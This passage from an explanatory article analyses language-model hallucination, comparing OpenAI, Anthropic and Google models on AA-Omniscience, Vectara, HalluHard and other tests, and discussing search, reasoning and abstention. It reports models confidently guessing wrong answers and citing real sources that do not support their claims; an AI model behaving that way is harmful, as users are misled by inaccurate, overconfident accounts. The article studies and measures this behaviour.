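OpenAI's stated reason was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct claims as well as more false ones. This is consistent with the figures: o3 attempted about 29 more questions per hundred than o1 did, and gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. But it doesn't explain why o3 was readier to answer, and OpenAI wrote that understanding the cause would take more research. Training that rewards correct final answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones could make a model readier to answer, for the same reason that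 accuracy tests reward guessing, but the system card includes no test of this explanation.

OpenAI added that smaller models like o4-mini know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Knowing less explains o4-mini's low accuracy, but not why it attempted more questions than o1 despite knowing fewer answers. Small models don't have to attempt so many, since the later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the SimpleQA questions.

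GPT-5 reversed the rise in August 2025, but the size of the drop depends on the test. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was 6 percentage points lower than o3's. On prompts like those ChatGPT users write, with browsing on, its share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's. OpenAI also tested long answers, including biographies, using prompts from the public collections LongFact and FActScore. It reported that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without browsing. Search therefore can't be the only reason for the improvement.

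### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6

OpenAI's newer system cards present hallucination differently. The contents list of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a heading for cases flagged by users but none for SimpleQA or PersonQA. The same is true of *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on real conversations in which users had pointed out a mistake. Identifying details had been removed from the conversations. OpenAI also says that Sol came close to the reliability of GPT-6 Astra, a more expensive model that was the company's flagship in September 2026.

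Choosing conversations because they contain flagged mistakes can favour a new model. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same ones. If we test both only on questions the old model got wrong, the new model will look far better even though it is no more reliable overall. How much this affects Sol's result depends on which models made the flagged mistakes. The comparison is fairer if most of those mistakes came from models older than both Sol and its predecessor.

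OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT's free plan on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated model made factual errors at a higher rate than the earlier version on all six of OpenAI's measures. It was still more accurate than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. OpenAI showed the rates only in a chart.

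Part of that rise could come from how errors are counted, because cutting easy facts from an answer raises the share of its claims that are false. But the update also scored lower on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, falling from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Although its answers there were 12% shorter, OpenAI adjusts the score for length, so the drop suggests that the answers themselves got somewhat worse.

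### Knowing more and guessing more

The best outside record comes from Artificial Analysis, whose AA-Omniscience test has models answer hard questions without web search. The table covers the original set of 6,000 questions. Most rows use figures published by Jackson and colleagues by March 2026. The row for GPT-5.5 dates from April, and those for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra date from September. All numbers are percentages. For models with several settings, the table uses a reasoning setting, usually the highest.

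| Model | Released | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35 | 45 | 69 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 38 | 54 | 87 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 25 | 60 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41 | 49 | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 38 | 32 | 51 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 44 | 45 | 80 |
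| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 52 | 42 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | at most 65 | at most 21 | at most 60 |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 28 | 28 | 39 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 22 | 22 | 29 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 32 | 32 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 46 | 32 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 46 | 33 | 61 |
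| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 28 | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | about 73 |
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 24 | 66 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 39 | 53 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 56 | 40 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55 | 22 | 50 |

The AA-Omniscience Index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1's figure in the fourth column is calculated by subtracting its Index from its accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's limits come from the same formula. Jackson and colleagues gave it an Index of 44, and its accuracy was at most 65%, the third-highest accuracy on their list. It therefore answered at most about 21% of all questions wrong, well below GPT-5.5's 37%.

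The last column, the figure that Artificial Analysis publishes as the hallucination rate, has no steady trend. OpenAI's rate more than doubled from GPT-4o to o3, dropped to 51% at GPT-5.1 and then went back above 80%. Anthropic's rate mostly rose. Accuracy increased much more consistently at all three companies.

Claude Fable 5.1 answered three times as many questions correctly as Claude 4 Sonnet, but it also guessed more. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Across all questions, the two models gave wrong answers at almost the same rate, 24% for Fable 5.1 and 22% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A user would still be better off with Fable 5.1, since about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with half of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

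The rates may differ partly because the models missed different questions. Fable 5.1's 73% is a share of only the 33 questions in every hundred that it didn't answer correctly, and these were probably among the hardest. Claude 4 Sonnet's 29% is a share of 78 in every hundred, including many that a better-informed model would find easy. A model may also be less likely to decline a question when it has learned something about the subject, which would fit the finding that a familiar name can stop a model from refusing.

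Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, correct answers rose from 38% to 57% of all questions, but wrong answers also rose, from 32% to 37%. If GPT-5.5 had guessed only as often as GPT-5.1 when it lacked the right answer, its wrong answers would have fallen to about 22%.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, but the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 40% to 22%, almost entirely because the newer model declined to answer more often. This improvement came within three months, which suggests that a developer can quite quickly make a model less ready to guess without reducing its knowledge.

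Hallucination rates can differ even between versions of a model with the same name. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is the one in the table, answered 20% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 38%. The August 2024 version answered 24% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 59%. A comparison between a new model and "GPT-4o" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the version.

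### The leaders since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, Grok 4 was the most accurate model and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest Index, at 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Claude's lead to its low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, mainly to their models' accuracy.

Gemini 3 Pro took the lead within days, with an Index of 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's, and only four of the 40 models tested by then had an Index above zero. Most of them gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

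Early coverage often confused the two rates. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and defines the latter as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That definition can't be right, because correct and incorrect answers would then add up to 142% of the total. By March 2026, the same model's figures were 56% and 91%, so results on this test also move by two or three points without a new version.

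By September, the highest accuracy had risen from about 40% to 67%, and the highest Index from about 5 to 44. The hallucination rate of the most accurate model at each stage was 64% (Grok 4), then 91% (Gemini 3 Pro), 86% (GPT-5.5) and 73% (Fable 5.1). Wrong answers stayed near 40% of all questions for the first three models, then dropped to 24% for Fable 5.1.

In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and released the revised test as version 1.1. The table gives results on that version as of 1 November 2026, again in percent and without search. The Index is now called the net score. Artificial Analysis published three models' net scores, Fable 5.1's accuracy and the two Gemini models' hallucination rates. The other figures follow from these or from the models' places in its rankings.

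| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66 | at most 18 | at most 53 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | about 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48 | 2 to 4 | 4 | at most 46 |

Google's two models, Carbon and Argon, decline to answer far more readily than Anthropic's. Carbon gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1, but less than a quarter as many wrong ones. Argon answered at most half of the questions correctly, but hardly ever gave a wrong answer to the rest.

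We can't directly compare these figures with those for the original set, but Fable 5.1 was tested on both versions and so provides a rough check. Its accuracy was 67% on the old set and 68% on the new one, and its share of wrong answers fell from 24% to 22%. Most models scored lower on the new version. The change of questions therefore can't easily explain why the share of wrong answers fell from 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Google's models very probably did improve.

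The results of 1 November don't include two newer models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the 17 November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) mentions Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI used for comparison.

### Does Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinate 4.2% of the time?

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 13 November 2026) reported that Carbon hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1, a figure it dated to an update on 7 November. According to Voss, this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

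Six days before that update, Artificial Analysis listed hallucination rates of 11% for Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon would also fit Voss's description if it answered between 45% and 48% of the questions correctly, so the article most likely attributed Argon's figure to Carbon. The 4.2% could also be a share of all questions, since Carbon answered nearly 5% of them wrong. It is least likely that Carbon's rate really fell from 11% to 4.2% in under a week with no new version of the model.

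Voss also called Carbon unreleased, which was out of date. Google unveiled it on 28 October and first gave it to a group of cybersecurity defenders, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). NewsBricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that it became available on 10 November to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan.

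The article makes a similar mistake in saying that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. In April, Jackson and colleagues listed a version of Grok 4.20 at 22%, but that was a share of the questions it hadn't answered correctly, so the rate across all questions would be lower.

### Vectara's two sets of articles

Published figures from Vectara's summary test seem to show a sharp rise in hallucination from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports the 0.7% rate from Vectara's leaderboard of 16 October 2025. On the later leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro has a rate of 13.6%, almost twenty times as high.

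Vectara measured all the rates below, which are the percentages of summaries that contained hallucinations. The models summarized articles supplied to them, so web search plays no part. Vectara's old set of articles had about 1,000 mostly short documents. Its new set has more than 7,700, some of them very long, in fields such as law and medicine.

| Model | Old articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
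| Finix S1-32B (Ant Group) | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 7 |

Each row shows how changing the articles affected a single model's rate. GPT-4o's rate rose more than sixfold, and Finix's tripled. Harder articles can therefore account for most of the apparent rise from 0.7% to 13.6%.

The differences down the last column show the effect of the model. OpenAI's rate fell from 9.6% for GPT-4o to 7% for GPT-5.4, a figure Voss takes from the July 2026 leaderboard. Google's rate nearly doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Between those two versions, Gemini's accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 56%, so a model can recall many more facts and still become less faithful to a text it is given.

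### Why the tests disagree

GPT-5 had lower error rates than o3 on three measures, but the size of the drop varied widely. The share of wrong answers fell by 13% on SimpleQA (from 46% to 40%) and by about 9% on AA-Omniscience (from 54% to 49%), while the share of false claims on prompts like those ChatGPT users write fell by 65%.

The two quizzes mostly test whether the weights contain an obscure fact. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 answered 55% of questions correctly and o3 answered 54%, so most of GPT-5's small improvement came from abstaining. Ordinary requests depend less on obscure facts, and with browsing on, a model can look things up. It can then improve by searching better, reading its sources more carefully or leaving out doubtful details, none of which helps much on a closed-book quiz. The results for long answers without browsing fit this explanation, because a model that can choose what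 to include can stick to facts it has learned well.

Test makers also make their quizzes harder as models improve. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the test makers then remove the 50 easiest, all of which it got right. It now answers 30 of 50 correctly, so its error rate has doubled from 20% to 40% even though the model hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis dropped easy questions from AA-Omniscience, so a chart that joined scores from the old and new versions of the test would hide some of the models' progress.

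Finally, a developer's choice about when a model should decline to answer can affect the rate of wrong answers more than several months of progress in knowledge. GPT-5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than the three later GPT-5 models in the table, although they all knew more. Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.5 would therefore suggest that hallucination was getting worse, while comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 would show wrong answers falling from 49% to 37%.

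### Falling rates and rising totals

Even if the hallucination rate really falls, the total number of hallucinations can rise if people use the model much more. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million factual questions a day and gets 10% wrong, which makes 10 million errors. If a year later it gets 5% wrong but answers 400 million questions a day, it makes 20 million errors.

Lawyers have filed court documents that cite judgments a chatbot made up. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving such citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

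The tracker therefore added about 1,400 cases in a year. Models may have been inventing more citations, but very different sequences of events would produce the same number. The figures below are made up, apart from the rounded totals in the last column.

| | Filings written with AI | Share in which someone catches an invented citation | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
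| Latest year, if only use grew | 140,000 | 1% | 1,400 |
| Latest year, if the rate halved | 280,000 | 0.5% | 1,400 |
| Latest year, if the rate quadrupled | 35,000 | 4% | 1,400 |

The share in the third column also depends on how carefully judges and opposing lawyers check. They probably checked more carefully once they had heard of such cases, which would raise the count even if the filings were no worse. Not all lawyers use the newest models, and some may have pasted citations from a free chatbot without turning on search. Each case counts once, whether the filing has one false citation or 23.

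Voss's article contains errors elsewhere, so its exact numbers may be wrong, but a much smaller rise would raise the same problem. To separate growth in AI use from a change in the hallucination rate, someone would have to know how many filings lawyers wrote with AI each year and check a random sample of those filings for invented citations.

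## Do search, longer reasoning or declining to answer stop it?

Search, longer reasoning and declining to answer can all reduce hallucination, but none of them stops it. Search helps most, because it can give the model facts that its weights lack. But even when a leading model could search, nearly a third of its claims on hard questions failed a check against their sources, and most of the failed claims cited a real source.

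### What search changes

When a chatbot has a search tool, the model can write a query instead of an answer. The software runs the query and adds text from some of the results to the conversation. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it now predicts from the added text too. Suppose a festival archive names Kari Solvang as the director of *The Salt Orchard*, the invented film. Once that page is in the conversation, the probability of her name could rise from 0.25 to nearly 1, although the weights haven't changed.

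Search removes most errors on short questions. Without search, GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking 55%. With search, a version of GPT-4o reached 90% and GPT-5 Thinking 95.1%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Since about 3% of the questions are faulty, there is little left to gain. But SimpleQA suits search unusually well, because each question has one short answer that doesn't change. OpenAI has also published the answers, so a search could occasionally find the answer list.

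Search adds new ways for the model to go wrong. The model may not search at all, or it may pick a page about a different film with the same title. The page may also be wrong. If dozens of websites have copied the mistake of naming the producer of *The Salt Orchard* as its director, a search will find them, and the model will repeat the mistake with a citation. Even with a good page, the model can misread it or add a scene that the page doesn't mention.

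*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On the hardest set, leading models that don't reason before answering, such as GPT-4.1, got almost nothing right. The researchers sought questions for that set that such models fail, so the score doesn't measure how often ordinary searches go wrong.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

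*HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers. The researchers, from EPFL in Switzerland and two German institutes, wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. One asks how survival analysis, a family of statistical methods, handles incomplete observations. Another asks for five libraries for the programming language Scala that implement a particular protocol. A language model playing the user then adds two follow-up questions. Except in coding, the prompt tells the tested model to cite its source wherever it relies on one.

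To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each field except coding and checked up to five claims from each reply. An automated judge searched the web, opened pages and PDFs, and checked whether the cited source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination, but an admission of uncertainty did not. For coding, the judge looked for invented installation steps, imports and function calls, and the whole reply counted as a hallucination if it contained any of these.

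The table shows hallucination rates in percent for the two models tested both with and without search. The averages mix two units, because the first three fields are scored by claim and coding is scored by reply.

| Field | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
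| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, but nearly all of the gain came from research and medicine, and Opus did slightly worse in coding. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, search halved the hallucination rate in coding but didn't help with legal cases. Users therefore can't assume that search will help with every kind of request.

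For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two checks separately. With search, the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference, meaning one that doesn't exist or has details wrong, fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. These groups overlap, because a paper that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the bad references from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

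| Research questions, % of claims | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2 Thinking's bad references but barely changed how often it cited real sources for claims they didn't support. Even when its reference was good, the source failed to support the claim about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Opus, so a working link is weak evidence that the claim is supported.

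Part of the explanation is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models couldn't open from their search results. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which it could probably read in full. GPT-5.2 may have chosen more authoritative sources and then written about them without access to their text.

The checks also failed any claim that the source supported only in part, so some of these hallucinations are small. The judge makes mistakes too. On more than 120 claims from ten replies, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content, so the rates for unsupported content could be off by several points. All the models came out between August and December 2025, and newer ones may do better.

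Larger models hallucinated less. Without search, the average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. Opus's rate was about 20 points lower than Haiku's, and giving Opus a search tool lowered it by another 30.

In the three fields that required citations, the rates rose over the conversation. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later. Harder questions may also explain some of the rise, because the researchers told the simulated user to ask specific follow-ups. In coding, the rate fell, probably because the task narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

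### When longer reasoning helps

Writing out intermediate steps before replying helps when a model can work out the answer from those steps. DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" this way. A model can also test whether 9677 is prime by dividing it by each of the 25 primes below its square root, or check a derivation line by line.

If a model never learned the name of a film's director, reasoning can't produce it and can at most narrow the choice. In the earlier example, the model gave Nils Aaberg a probability of 0.30 and Kari Solvang 0.25, and split the rest among three other names. If the model recalls while reasoning that Aaberg died before the film was made, Solvang becomes the most likely name, at about 36%, but a reply that names her would still be wrong almost two times out of three.

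The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps with factual questions is mixed, as we would expect if some errors come from using knowledge poorly and others from lacking it. In *HalluHard*, turning reasoning on lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. But DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (76.8% against 75.8%). The effect also varied by subject. For GPT-5.2, reasoning lowered the rate on legal cases but slightly raised it on medical guidelines. For GPT-5 in coding, it lowered the rate for three programming languages but raised it for Python, from 28.7% to 34.7%.

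More reasoning isn't always better than a little. Fan and colleagues varied the effort setting on legal cases, without search:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, hallucination rate (%) | GPT-5.2, different sources cited | Opus 4.5, hallucination rate (%) | Opus 4.5, different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 647 | – | – |
| Low | 28.8 | 798 | 46.2 | 734 |
| Medium | 33.5 | 882 | 44.7 | 895 |
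| High | 25.7 | 920 | 44.8 | 1,073 |

For GPT-5.2, most of the improvement came from the first step. Opus's rate of false claims hardly changed, but it cited 46% more sources at high effort than at low effort, so its longer replies probably contained more false claims in total.

Reasoning models also did well in a ranking by HKU Business School in Hong Kong, which tested how well 37 models avoided factual errors and stayed consistent with their context. GPT-5's Thinking and Auto modes took the first two places. But the models differ in many other ways, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

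Reasoning might also help a model detect when it is about to guess, and decline to answer instead. On short questions about obscure subjects, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined far more often than GPT-5.2 without reasoning. DeepSeek's models declined less often with reasoning, and Fan and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which adding reasoning also made models decline less. The effect seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

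### What declining costs

Developers can train a model to decline by changing the example answers in fine-tuning, or by using reinforcement learning that rewards an abstention less than a correct answer but more than a wrong one. These rewards set a threshold for how confident the model should be before it answers. An open rubric states such a threshold in the prompt, whereas training makes it the model's default.

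Methods that withhold wrong answers also withhold some correct ones, because a model can be as unsure of a fact it has learned as it is of a guess. The table shows the number of wrong answers avoided per correct answer lost for Recall Rewrite, the 2026 fine-tuning method by Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, and for two results from Kalai and colleagues' tests. The last column shows the ratio a model would achieve by withholding answers at random.

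| Method | Wrong avoided | Correct lost | Wrong avoided per correct lost | The same ratio at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall Rewrite (claims in 500 requested biographies) | about 7,000 | 2,500 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 with the consistency check (per 100 questions) | 30 | 7 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5-mini declining by choice, compared with guessing when told to (per 100 questions) | 55.9 | 5.8 | 9.6 | 3.5 |

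Recall Rewrite was only somewhat better than chance at removing false claims rather than true ones. Losing the true claims is worthwhile only if the harm from a false claim is more than about a third of the benefit from a true one. Most people would accept that loss for medical advice, but perhaps not for a list of films to watch. The two GPT-5 models were much better at choosing what to withhold, but on short questions, where a model has only one answer to give or withhold.

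Models often fail to decline questions on the subjects where they most need to. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about real but obscure things and about things that don't exist. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which they had made up. Models tended to decline the questions about invented artworks and papers, but to make up answers about the obscure real ones.

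The researchers suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile but too few to make it reliable. This fits the case of Andrej Karpathy, whose familiar name seems to have stopped Claude from declining to answer. Similarly, a model that correctly rejects an invented film title may still make up the plot of a real but little-known film.

Martin Monperrus, a researcher, informally ran this test by asking models about himself. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false claims, while GPT-5.1 made two. A large Qwen3 model replied that there was no widely recognised figure by that name and gave no biography. Monperrus accepts that statement as true but counts the reply as a different kind of failure. One person is far too small a sample for ranking models, but the Qwen reply shows that a model that declines too readily can leave the user without an answer.

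Models also declined much less often in long answers than on short questions. In a long answer such as a film review, a model would seldom need to refuse the whole request, but it would need to leave out the scenes and quotations it is unsure of, and readers can't see what has been left out.

### Three ways to ask for a film review

The simplest way is to ask for a review and let the model write it from memory. This can work for the director and main plot of a famous film, but its scenes, dialogue and quotes from critics are still risky. For an obscure film, almost everything is risky.

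A user can instead paste in a synopsis and ask the model to rely on it, which makes the task closer to summarising than recalling. Models tend to do better at this when the text is short. On Vectara's original articles, most of which were short, even GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of only 1.5%. Vectara later replaced those articles, partly because so many models had clustered at the top of its leaderboard.

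But a synopsis may not describe the acting and rarely quotes critics, so a model writing a review from one could fill those gaps from what it learned in training. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) tested something similar by asking models for a figure that the supplied document didn't contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing one 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%.

GPT-5.5's result contrasts with its frequent guessing on AA-Omniscience, which provides no document. The model seems much better at detecting when a fact is missing from a text than when one is missing from its weights. However, a direct question about a missing figure is easier to decline than a request for a lively review, which doesn't mention any particular missing fact.

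The third way is to turn on search and require a source for each claim. Requiring sources without search can make things worse, because the model has to produce the references from memory too. In *HalluHard*, more than a third of Opus's claims on research questions had a bad reference when it had to cite sources without search.

None of these tests used film reviews, so the following comparison is an inference from them:

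| Error | With a synopsis in the prompt | With search and a source for each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong director or year | Mostly gone, if the synopsis gives them | Mostly gone |
| Invented scene | Less likely, but a vague synopsis leaves room for one | Still possible, and the user can look for the scene on the cited page |
| Invented quotation from a critic | No help, unless the user also pastes in reviews | Still possible, and the user can search the review for the words |
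| Scene that the user wrongly assumes exists | Easier to reject if it contradicts the plot, but a synopsis can't rule out a passing remark | Much the same, unless the search finds a script |
| Mistake in the source | Likely to survive | Likely to survive, unless another source disagrees |

The two methods work well together. To get a reliable review, a user can paste in a detailed synopsis and one or two published reviews, and ask the model to put the supporting sentence next to each scene or quotation. The user can then search for that sentence in the original text. This takes a minute or two and would have exposed every invented quotation in the *Megalopolis* trailer, if someone had the real reviews. It won't help with opinions about the acting or photography, which are better left to someone who has seen the film.

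How the user asks also matters. "Does this film mention Hitler?" is safer than "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" If a reply looks doubtful, repeating the question in a new conversation is better than asking "Are you sure?" in the old one. The new conversation doesn't contain the original mistake, and GPT-4 identified most of its own false claims when researchers asked about them in a separate conversation. Two matching answers are still only weak evidence that the answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

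### Does it help to say "do not make things up"?

Such an instruction can make a model less likely to guess, but it can't supply a missing fact. The best evidence comes from Kalai and colleagues' experiment with stated penalties. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised every model's score when the penalty was one point, but the models were still far too confident at higher penalties.

Instructions that state no penalty for wrong answers also leave many errors. The AA-Omniscience prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, yet GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it didn't get right. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, although the researchers had told it to answer only if it knew. Neither prompt used the words "do not make things up", and neither result shows how much worse the model would have done without the instruction. Still, both results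 are good reasons not to rely on a general warning.

A narrower instruction, such as "describe only scenes that appear in this synopsis", is probably more useful than "do not make things up", because both the model and the user can check the claims against the synopsis. With the broader instruction, the user would already need to know the film to check whether the model had followed it.
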